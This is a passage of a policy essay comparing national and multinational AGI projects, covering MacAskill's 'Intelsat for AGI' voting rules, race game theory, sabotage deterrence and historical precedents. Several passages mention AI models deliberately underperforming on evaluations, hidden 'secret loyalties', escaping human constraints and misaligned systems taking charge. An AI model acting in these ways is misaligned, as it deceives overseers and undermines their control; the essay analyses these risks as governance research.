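4. **Distribution.** The project shares the results through remote access, weaker versions in secure data centres and perhaps published weights.

Brundage considers the third step the most dangerous. If the members pooled their knowledge before they could protect it, a thief could take everyone's advances at once. He also wants a public debate before that step about how much risk to accept, for example whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is acceptable in exchange for the next level of capability.

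Starting with security and safety work also has a political advantage. That work would be worth doing even if the members never agreed to build anything together, and rivals can test each other's models without settling who will own AGI. Brundage also doesn't require a ban on development outside the project. He expects the project to have so much computing power and talent that a small competitor couldn't catch up even by ignoring safety.

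He is less definite about who would be in charge. He wants many parties to sign off on the biggest decisions. He suggests that people chosen by lot could make some of them, because a country with a secret project of its own might use its vote to slow the shared one down. He isn't sure how to handle military uses and leaves open how companies would make money from the results. He thinks the biggest obstacle to a CERN for AI is the lack of a plan detailed enough to answer such questions.

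### A single body with permission to build AGI

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in a 2023 paper of the same name, is the fullest version of the sole-developer model. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. It would concentrate on safety, work under tight security and share the benefits among its members. Anyone could still build narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. The paper deliberately does not address whether states would accept the moratorium or what laws would enforce it.

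Hassabis has proposed something looser. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked him whether he would support a pause in developing bigger models if every other company agreed to one. He said he thought he would. According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he then described an international equivalent of CERN in which the world's best minds would "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", with help from philosophers, economists and social scientists. So companies would compete until AGI was close and then finish the work together. Hassabis didn't explain who would decide when AGI was close, and a company in the lead would have a strong incentive to deny that it was. He also conceded that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". The journalist Robert Wright, whose newsletter the blog quotes, observed that such an offer is easy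 to make while nobody expects the other companies to accept.

Hassabis's most detailed proposal since then is much more modest. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) calls for an American standards body to test frontier models. Developers would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release, the same period as in Executive Order 14409, and would later have to pass the body's tests to sell in the United States. The body could coordinate a slowdown if things became serious enough, and Hassabis hopes it would lead to shared international standards. The essay does not propose a joint laboratory, although Hassabis thinks AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, is probably only a few years away. By August he was giving up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind and pressing for independent oversight, according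 to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table, Hassabis calls for a* (2026).

### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has worked out in the most detail who would join a joint project, what they would pay and how they would vote. His draft treaty, discussed earlier, appears in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). He named the plan "Intelsat for AGI" after the organisation through which several countries built the first global satellite communications network. His main idea is that most of the benefit of a joint project would come from giving other countries real influence over a few decisions, while the United States ran it day to day.

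The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the semiconductor industry. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will take part. China and Taiwan could both join later, with Taiwan using the name "Chinese Taipei", as it already does at the World Trade Organization.

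Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The companies hired to develop AGI would carry out training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would speed up AI development. He would rather have AGI earlier if its developer had a big enough lead to slow down or stop at the most dangerous point.

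The treaty would also require members to stop anyone else on their territory from training a model with more than 10^27 calculations unless the project approved. That is about 50 times as many as went into GPT-4, and a two-hundredth of what Berg and Ho thought a US national project could manage in one run. A company could get permission if inspectors could verify that it wasn't giving the model the ability to automate a meaningful part of AI research. This makes the treaty a little more lenient than Forethought's summary of the plan, which describes a ban on all outside frontier training. In a companion note, Forethought argues for restricting only the most dangerous abilities, AI research above all, while encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting.

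Countries that don't join would get something for staying out of the race. To be "in good standing", a country must verifiably have done no training above the threshold without permission and must not have attacked a member, including by hacking. In return it would get:

- a share of the profits
- cheap but restricted access to some of the project's models
- the right to trade in products made with AI
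- a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty

Only members could buy frontier chips, which would give nonmembers in good standing a reason to join. Countries that are neither members nor in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

### What the United States could decide alone

Investors would have votes in proportion to their share of the project. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. The plan reserves 10 percent for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 percent would go on sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

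Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. The treaty's list of major decisions includes:

- which company develops the AI
- limits on the values and loyalties that developers may give it
- when to deploy a model or publish its weights
- who may join, and which non-members are in good standing
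- enforcement, and changes to the treaty itself

The power this gives the United States depends on which shares carry votes. Only countries can vote, so any equity that companies buy carries no votes. The reserved 10 percent probably doesn't either, because the treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, and because the board would seat only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. The table shows three possibilities and assumes that "two thirds" means two thirds of the votes that countries can cast.

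| Equity that votes | Total points | US share of votes | Points needed for two thirds | Points the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, with countries buying everything on sale | 100 | 52.0% | 66.7 | 14.7 |
| All except the reserved 10 percent | 90 | 57.8% | 60 | 8 |
| The founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | 44.7 | None |

In all three cases, the United States can make an ordinary decision alone. It can also block any decision, because the other countries together always hold less than half of the votes.

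To carry a major decision, the United States would need the support of at least five of the eight other founders. The plan doesn't specify how those eight divide their votes, but if they hold equal shares, each has just under 1.9 points, and five of them bring the American total to 61.4. That is enough when 90 points vote. When all 100 do, the threshold is 66.7, and the United States would need another 5.3 points from the other founders or later investors. If no country outside the founding group supported the decision, all eight would have to agree, and their combined total with the United States would be only just enough, at 67 points.

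A major decision needs the support of at least six of the nine founders, so any four can block it together. The four semiconductor countries could therefore stop a deployment that all the Five Eyes wanted. The nine founders together hold 67 percent of the votes. A reader who commented on the note on LessWrong, an online forum, mistakenly attributed that whole share to the Five Eyes and called the scheme a permanent world dictatorship by them. The reader's main worry still applies, because nine rich countries could make every major decision without anyone else's consent.

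The biggest weakness is the treaty's voting rule. Forethought's summary says major decisions need the agreement of six of the nine founders, but the treaty text requires only two thirds of the votes. Before other countries bought any equity, the United States would hold 52 of the founders' 67 points of voting equity, or 77.6 percent of the votes. It could then make any major decision alone, including rewriting the treaty. It would lose that power only once countries outside the founding group held more than 11 points, since 52 is exactly two thirds of 78. That might never happen if companies bought most of the shares on sale.

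Under the treaty as written, the project would begin as a US national project with foreign investors, since the other governments couldn't block anything. The founders' rule makes it joint. If the two-thirds threshold counted all equity, including the silent part, all nine founders would have to agree to every major decision until other countries bought in. A final treaty would need to specify both the founders' rule and which equity counts toward the two thirds.

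The list of major decisions leaves out some important choices. A supermajority has to agree on a policy for how fast to scale up AI, but within that policy the United States could apparently decide alone when to start the next training run. The project can also change the 10^27 threshold, seemingly by simple majority. The treaty doesn't define deployment. If deployment means only release to outside users, the United States could use a new model for AI research inside the project without asking anyone, and many people think the greatest danger will begin when AI is used this way.

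### Why the United States might join

A country that leads in AI has reasons to refuse to share it. The United States would have to give up sole control of major decisions, put half the computing power abroad and stop its own companies from training frontier models independently. MacAskill suspects it might also refuse to give the other founders a way to shut down the data centres. The Pentagon wouldn't let Anthropic restrict how the military used Claude, so the same officials seem unlikely to give the Netherlands and South Korea a say over when to deploy AGI.

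MacAskill thinks the United States could still gain from joining, partly because other countries would share the cost. He estimates that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the founders divided that cost according to their equity, the United States would pay $520 billion and the other eight founders would pay $150 billion between them. Splitting the $150 billion equally would cost New Zealand almost $19 billion, around 7 percent of its annual GDP, so the shares would have to differ. The founders' rule protects small countries that pay less, because each founder counts once, however little it invests.

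The saving would be useful, but the United States could probably pay for the project alone. Access to chips is a stronger reason for a joint project. Members could promise American developers priority access, persuade manufacturers to expand, and refuse to supply countries such as China and Russia. MacAskill also expects a joint project to attract researchers who wouldn't work for the US government alone. Foreign experts might not want to help one country dominate the world, and some Americans might feel the same, particularly under a president they disliked.

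MacAskill lists threats that could give the other founders enough leverage to demand this. They could withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China, stop their citizens from working on American AI projects, and close their markets to American AI. They could also start a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that now sells more than half of the world's large airliners. A few might threaten cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but he thinks governments would act very differently if they believed that AGI was close and could leave them powerless. The threats might not have to be very credible to persuade the United States, because it would keep most of the control.

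The threat over equipment is the most serious. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But ASML depends on American components, so the United States could retaliate. An embargo would also work slowly, because it would delay new factories but not stop the chips already in American data centres. Other countries would therefore have the most leverage years before AGI, when their governments are least likely to be frightened enough to use it. This is one reason MacAskill's advice that they form a coalition before approaching the United States makes sense.

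A European rival isn't yet much of a threat, because the new laboratory's €1 billion is a tiny fraction of what the largest American technology companies spend each year. Withholding talent might work faster than building a rival, since researchers can resign within weeks, but a government would struggle to stop its citizens from moving to California.

MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. They would then accept much larger sacrifices and take foreign threats more seriously. But he thinks they are more likely to regard AI as a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet, in which case they will care mostly about sharing costs. He suggests that supporters of a joint project could, for example, make politicians more aware that an intelligence explosion might come soon.

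### What MacAskill doubts

MacAskill calls the details of his proposal "almost certainly off-base" and considers its membership unfair to most of the world's people, but he defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give anyone outside the United States a real say over AGI. He worries that a joint project would be more bureaucratic than a purely American one, and so could fall behind its competitors or make mistakes that let an AI take control. More participants would also make secrets harder to keep. He fears that the project would concentrate power and might make worse decisions than well-regulated companies, and nobody has much experience of governing anything like it.

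He has also become less sure that the world needs such a project since he first wrote the proposal, and he gives two reasons in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself only moderately through better software without a matching increase in chips. He also thinks it more likely that companies will solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, because customers want products that behave. Either development would weaken the case for a monopoly on AGI, whose main purpose is to gain time during a sudden and dangerous acceleration.

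## Which model would better prevent a race, an accident or an abuse of power?

Supporters of both models want to prevent a reckless race between states, an accident in which people lose control of an AI, and an abuse of power by whoever commands it. Neither model does best on all three. A national project needs fewer people to agree and can probably move faster, while a joint project gives more governments the standing to object. Whether either model would stop a race depends mainly on China, which would be outside an American national project and probably outside a joint one at first.

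### A lead that buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead over China has the odd consequence that speeding up American development could reduce racing, according to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). If the government merged the computing power of American companies, the country's lead might grow. The United States could then go slowly between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is most valuable.

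Safety researchers also need capable models to work on. Results from weak models may not hold for stronger ones, and strong models can do some of the research. On this view, a project that slows down early wastes time, because much of the useful work can't start until better models exist.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that racing reduces the time for safety research, which it is supposed to increase. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. The paper also borrows a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as it can handle AI more capable than any it has built. Tests can show that a developer is about to exceed what it can handle, but this helps only if the developer can then stop. A state committed to winning is less able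 to stop, so its safety tests are less useful.

The lead might not grow either. Forethought points out that China could merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, and try harder to steal American models. It might even blockade Taiwan to cut off chip supplies. And if American leaders had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. No way of organising the project would solve this last problem, because a lead makes AI safer only if the people in charge are willing to give up some of it, and a president would have appointed them to win.

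They would also have to know how long the lead was. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on AI governance, published in April 2026, notes that tests of models are unreliable, partly because a model may deliberately underperform. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit in Berkeley that wants to halt frontier AI.) A project might believe it is nine months ahead and plan a six-month pause, but if its rival has secretly copied the weights, the real lead may be a few weeks.

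The first part of the argument applies better to a joint project than the second part does. A joint project could combine the chips, money and suppliers of several rich countries and remove the competition among them. Forethought thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. But the partners would still have to agree to pause, and they would face the same uncertainty about what China had.

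### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two premises of the case for racing but argue that they lead to a different conclusion. The first premise is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed rival. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. A state that rejected either premise would have much less reason to race, but they argue that a state that accepts both should expect three dangers.

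The first is war. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would see an American project as a threat to their state's existence, and they would have to act before the project succeeded. They might try a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk:

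- Its rivals haven't noticed how important superintelligence is. But then there is nobody to race against.
- It hides the project. This would be difficult, because the project would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.
- Its rivals think they can win. But then the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

The third possibility most weakens the lead-time argument, because a long lead gives a project time for safety work but also gives a rival its strongest reason to attack. Espionage creates a similar problem, since China could end the American lead by stealing the models but would have more reason to use force if it couldn't steal them.

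The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they think the military premise makes it more likely and worse. To gain a decisive advantage, a state would have to outpace other countries' AI as well as their armies. This implies very rapid progress around the level of superintelligence, perhaps because AI has taken over AI research, and safety methods might not keep up. Losing control would be worse because an AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the state that built it.

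The third danger is to democracy. The few people who controlled such a system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the country as over foreign enemies. Because they had built it quickly and secretly, the public would have had little chance to set limits beforehand.

This is a strong reply to anyone who holds both premises, as Aschenbrenner does. It is weaker against someone who wants a national project for other reasons, such as preventing theft or keeping a general technological lead. If AI improves gradually, rivals can keep up, so a state gains less by leading and risks less by falling behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that a state might need to be many steps ahead to dominate the others. That lead would be hard to gain while rivals could steal models or sabotage data centres.

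The trap also applies to many joint projects. Katzke and Futerman apply their argument to an American-led coalition of democracies as well as to the United States alone. If China would fear one government with superintelligence, it would hardly feel safer facing a coalition of nine governments that had it.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Advocates of racing often treat the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. The difference matters for agreements, because a promise to hold back is worthless without punishment in a prisoner's dilemma, while in a trust dilemma each side mainly needs confidence that the other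 will hold back.

An invented example shows how the danger of an accident can turn one into the other. Two states each choose whether to race. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. Any race has a probability *p* of ending in a catastrophe in which both states lose 10 points. Without a catastrophe, a state that races alone gets 5 points and the other gets −3. If both race without a catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning and so gets 1 point on average.

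Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 5 − 15*p*. This is less than the 3 points for mutual restraint when *p* is more than 2/15, or about 13 percent. The table shows one state's average payoff on either side of that threshold.

| Its choice | *p* = 5%, rival holds back | *p* = 5%, rival races | *p* = 20%, rival holds back | *p* = 20%, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −3.35 | 3 | −4.4 |
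| Race | 4.25 | 0.45 | 2 | −1.2 |

With a 5 percent risk, a state does better by racing whether or not its rival races, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20 percent risk, it becomes a trust dilemma, in which a state should hold back if its rival does but race if its rival races.

Making the catastrophe worse doesn't change that last part, because once the rival is racing, the state faces the catastrophe whether it joins in or not, and the 10 points cancel out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result with a more elaborate mathematical model and calls the range in which states race despite expecting to lose by it the "suicide region". The result depends on assuming that a second racer adds no danger. In the example, if one racer creates a 20 percent risk, joining in stops being the best reply once it would push the risk above 49 percent.

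Whether a state holds back can therefore depend more on its trust in its rival than on its fear of the technology. With a 20 percent risk, a state in the example should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 76 percent chance that its rival will too. With a 40 percent risk, a 38 percent chance is enough. This is why Katzke and Futerman say verification needn't be perfect. The worse a race would be, the more doubt each side can tolerate about whether the other will hold back.

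They also give an example in which a rational government still races. The government estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If inspections could bring the chance of China building one below 10 percent, the government would stop by the same reasoning.

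Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a similar table. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoff for a mutual race because of the added risks. They then lower the payoff for racing alone until it equals the payoff for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. At this stage, the tie gives little protection against a race, because a state still loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races. The case for restraint then rests on their further claim that a state's choice affects its rival's. They think this is likely, since a state that races persuades others that they must race too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

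One objection is that a state and its citizens may have different payoffs. Mutual restraint could be best for both populations, while a government would prefer to race alone because it cares about its power over other governments. Suppose leaders value a victory at 8 points instead of 5. Racing alone is then worth 4.4 to them at a 20 percent risk, so they face a prisoner's dilemma even though their citizens face a trust dilemma. Companies that expect huge profits from AGI could also push a government to race. A joint project doesn't automatically solve this, because governments would still represent the member countries.

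*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes that the winner share the prize. In the example, if the winner had to pass 4 points to the loser, each would end up with 1. A side would then gain nothing by racing if its rival raced, and would score lower by racing than by holding back if its rival held back. But it would be difficult to make the winner share. A state or coalition with a decisive military advantage could break its promise, and the loser would know this from the start.

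### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject a Manhattan Project for AI because they expect rivals to sabotage it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state tries to dominate the others through AI because each expects its rivals to disable any such project. Rivals might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

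In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that nuclear deterrence has features MAIM lacks. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, and it isn't obvious which should provoke a response. A rival might miss the crucial step, or its attack might fail because the developer had moved its training elsewhere. The threat of sabotage may also be hard to believe. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

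Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the comparison with nuclear retaliation misses the point because MAIM aims to disable a project before it succeeds, which doesn't require a state to survive an attack and strike back. They do propose drawing a line at a large fleet of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. They also say that deterrence can work without an exact line, since nobody has taken down the American power grid even though the United States has never said exactly how it would respond.

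A state would still have to notice that its rival had crossed the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes how a state could miss an important advance, or mistake normal activity for a threat and attack needlessly. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that MAIM also assumes outsiders can stop progress in time once they detect it. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM at MIRI, worries that fully automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years.

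Even a believable threat may not deter a determined government. Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state loses its project whether it gives in or a rival destroys the project, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage could still slow such a state and make it spend money on defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence only to delay superintelligence, because bombs and cyberattacks can't destroy better algorithms or stop chips from improving.

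MAIM conflicts with strong security, which supporters of both national and joint projects want. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to spy on the project and interfere with it. If a project became immune to spying and hacking, its rivals could stop it only with missiles. The government could let rivals inspect the project in other ways, but it would have to offer this before its security shut them out.

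Hendrycks and Khoja argue persuasively that much of this danger comes from trying to build superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. A secured national project would create the same temptation to attack. It is less clear that governments should encourage threats of sabotage as a solution. Frelinger and Mueller of RAND (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would rather make the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's advance. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A country that can tolerate being second for a while has less reason to race or attack.

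### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher of MIRI compared four possible responses to advanced AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In the first, countries build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and probably use it for a long halt. In the second, the United States races to superintelligence through a national project. In the third, governments mostly leave companies alone. In the fourth, states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The table gives their risk ratings.

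| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Misuse" here includes terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and "harmful lock-in" means society gets stuck with bad values or institutions, such as a permanent dictatorship. The national project does well on misuse because it would keep dangerous models away from most people. Barnett and Scher reject it because it would have to do too many difficult things at once: stay ahead, avoid war, keep control of the AI, turn its technical lead into power over other countries and prevent its own leaders from seizing that power. MIRI adds that success might not last, because AI systems with goals of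 their own could end up in charge even if the United States won.

The ratings are the judgment of two researchers who consider extinction the default result of building superintelligence soon. Readers who think alignment is easier will disagree with the first column. The Forethought researchers who examined a single Western project put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which is one reason they worry more about abuse of power. Even readers who share that view would need to address the project's high ratings for war and lock-in, since those dangers don't depend on misaligned AI.

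None of the four scenarios is a joint project to build AGI. Such a project would need much of what an off switch needs, because its members would have to detect and stop large training runs elsewhere. But they would use the time gained to build AGI under supervision, whereas Barnett and Scher want to wait until scientists understand AI well enough to build AGI safely, which could take decades. A joint project could become a halt if its members decided the next step was too dangerous, and a halt could end in a joint project. The two plans have more in common at the start than their supporters' disagreements suggest.

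### A race between blocs

A joint project would end the race among its members. If China stayed outside, the coalition would still be racing China, possibly with Russia or others on China's side. The coalition might be so far ahead that it could slow down safely. But it would also have more chips and leave China with fewer neutral suppliers, so it could look even more threatening than a purely American project.

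China's prospects of keeping up depend partly on computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate compares only two sites, but the main cause of the difference, that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, affects China as a whole. The gap between Chinese and American models has been much smaller. Wildeford and Delaney put it at about six months in 2025, and Chinese companies can narrow it by distilling American models.

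A large American lead in chips makes an outright Chinese victory less likely, which weakens the argument that the United States must race to avoid losing. But it doesn't necessarily make peace more likely, because a government that has given up on catching up may turn to theft or sabotage, while one that thinks it still can has a reason to wait. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia might even prefer war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models.

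China may not have been racing to AGI at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 analysis by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support for the idea in public statements or in evidence about investment. Chinese officials have since become more open about the dangers. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from that month, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

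An essay doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, and a country that is behind has an interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down. But a trust dilemma requires both sides to believe that a race could destroy them, and it is now harder for Americans to claim that Chinese leaders have never considered this. The easiest next step is to talk about it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) recommends starting with talks between the two governments that include technical experts. These talks could later lead to an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

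MacAskill's proposal offers China less than that. China could join without a founder's say in major decisions, or stay out and accept the benefits for countries in good standing. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains that outsiders need such benefits because a country that fears domination may steal weights, cut corners on safety or attack. But Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power in the project.

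This leaves China depending on the goodwill of a coalition that might soon be able to ignore it. The offer would be more credible if China could inspect the project or withhold something the members needed. An agreement between China and the coalition to limit training on both sides might be better for stopping a race, with or without a shared laboratory. The United States could also make that agreement as the head of a national project. The coalition's advantage is that its members have already had to accept limits on each other and could extend the same rules to China.

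### One company, one state or a coalition

A company that built AGI first would probably have the least chance of ruling the world, because it has no army. Its government could watch it and step in if it became too powerful. But if a company did come to rule the world, Forethought thinks the result could be very bad. Corporate boards aren't designed to govern countries, and a chief executive could mislead or ignore the board. Even if the board kept control, the company's largest shareholders would hold the power.

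Democratic governments have courts, elections and long experience of restraining leaders. They also have armies, and no larger institution can easily step in if they misuse AGI. Forethought identifies several ways in which moving all Western development into one project would add to this danger:

- **Fewer watchdogs.** Rival developers have the knowledge and the motive to expose each other's misconduct. In a single project, fewer outsiders could detect a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency in an AI to serve one person or group.
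- **Less access.** Competing companies have to sell their best systems to keep customers. A monopoly could keep them for itself and leave everyone else much weaker.
- **Closer ties to the president.** Several companies can keep some distance from the government. A single project would depend on it and give it far more power.

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms for Claude because it owned the model. The government punished the company but didn't overrule it. In a national project, an official who objected to a military use could resign, but somebody else would carry out the order.

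A project's designers could reproduce some of these checks. For instance, many companies could adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and Congress could limit what the project was allowed to do. But Forethought's paper notes that competing companies open up their technology to survive, whereas a monopoly does so only while the policy lasts. The paper concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising development would probably be bad overall because it would concentrate power. In its view, whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects.

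Forethought's later note, *AGI and World Government*, favours a coalition of democracies if the first AGI project is likely to become a world government in practice. If one member turned authoritarian, the others could resist. They would also demand safeguards from the start, because each would fear domination by the rest. The note also argues, more controversially, against including every country. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people makes representation 100 million times broader, while extending the coalition to all 8 billion people makes it only 80 times broader.

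The two notes disagree less than they seem to, because the first compares one Western project with several, while the second considers only the case in which whoever builds AGI first becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Several regulated companies provide better protection if that case is unlikely. If it is likely, their competition would end when one of them pulled ahead, and putting several governments in charge would be safer.

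The argument from the number of people a coalition represents is weaker. The people of a democratic country don't automatically share control of its secret projects, and a coalition that represents hundreds of millions on paper could answer to nine leaders and a few officials. The argument also understates the harm of excluding most of humanity, since those excluded would have the most to fear from the coalition's decisions. Governments in a coalition can protect each other from a dictator, but this does little to protect people in other countries.

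The coalition's protection also depends on what its members can physically do. If American officials could seize the data centres and decrypt the weights, the other members' votes would have little effect in a crisis. MacAskill's proposal therefore divides the weights and puts half the computing power outside the United States.

### The cost of bureaucracy

Both kinds of project would probably be slower than a private company. Forethought expects any centralised project to be more bureaucratic than competing companies, and the members of a joint one might also demand contracts and jobs for their own countries. Delay would use up some of the lead that is supposed to give a project time to work on safety. A project could also be slow to fix a security flaw or react to an AI that was behaving dangerously.

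Some delay is useful, though. If six of nine founders must approve a deployment, one impatient government is less likely to push the project into releasing a dangerous model. But requiring the same agreement before engineers could shut down an escaping model would be disastrous. A joint project should therefore require broad agreement to go ahead but let a few people stop work immediately, with a vote afterwards on whether to resume.

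Any member with the power to stop a joint project could also threaten to stop it over an unrelated matter, such as a trade dispute. A national project could give the same power to a safety board and avoid bargaining with other governments, but the president might be able to replace the board more easily than he or she could remove a foreign government from a joint project.

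## What do earlier secret and joint projects show?

Supporters of both models cite historical precedents, usually the Manhattan Project or CERN. Intelsat and Urenco resemble an AGI project at least as closely. Intelsat is the satellite organisation that MacAskill took as his model, and Urenco is a company through which three European states share secret technology for enriching uranium.

| Project | Who controlled it | Who got in | What leaked | How it changed |
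|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The US Army, with a British veto on using the bomb | British and Canadian scientists, in some fields | Bomb designs, to the Soviet Union | Congress cut off the partners in 1946 |
| CERN | Member states, with one vote each | Scientists from member states and many others | Nothing, since it publishes its results | New members join under the same rules |
| Intelsat | The United States, with most of the votes | Close allies first, then much of the world | Little to leak, since members shared technical data | A new treaty capped the US vote at 40 percent |
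| Urenco | Britain, the Netherlands and Germany | Staff and contractors in the three countries | Centrifuge designs, to Pakistan | It grew and opened a plant in the United States |

### Britain's part in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The US Army ran it, but British scientists had helped to persuade the Americans that a bomb was possible. Leo Szilard told a Senate committee in 1945 that his American colleagues should have realised by autumn 1940 that they could produce enough uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. He blamed rules that stopped research groups from sharing their results. British scientists, who had no such rules, realised that enough uranium-235 could be produced and told Washington in mid-1941.

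Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Each country promised never to use the atomic bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it with third parties. The agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), also set up a committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to agree on the programme and divide scarce materials.

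Britain's veto over the use of the atomic bomb made the Manhattan Project partly joint. But the veto was never tested, because in July 1945, a month before the bombing of Hiroshima, Britain agreed to the bomb's use.

Britain's access to information was more limited. Scientists working in the same field could exchange everything, but the committee had to approve any sharing about the design and operation of large plants, knowledge a country would need to make its own bombs. Britain also let the US president decide what share of any post-war commercial benefits would be fair.

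### Secrecy among colleagues

Physicists began keeping atomic research secret before the army did, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Szilard started asking colleagues to hold back papers in February 1939, and by June 1940 a committee of scientists was reviewing papers on nuclear fission before publication. One withheld paper reported measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got these measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But a Soviet physicist noticed how little American journals were publishing about the atomic nucleus and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

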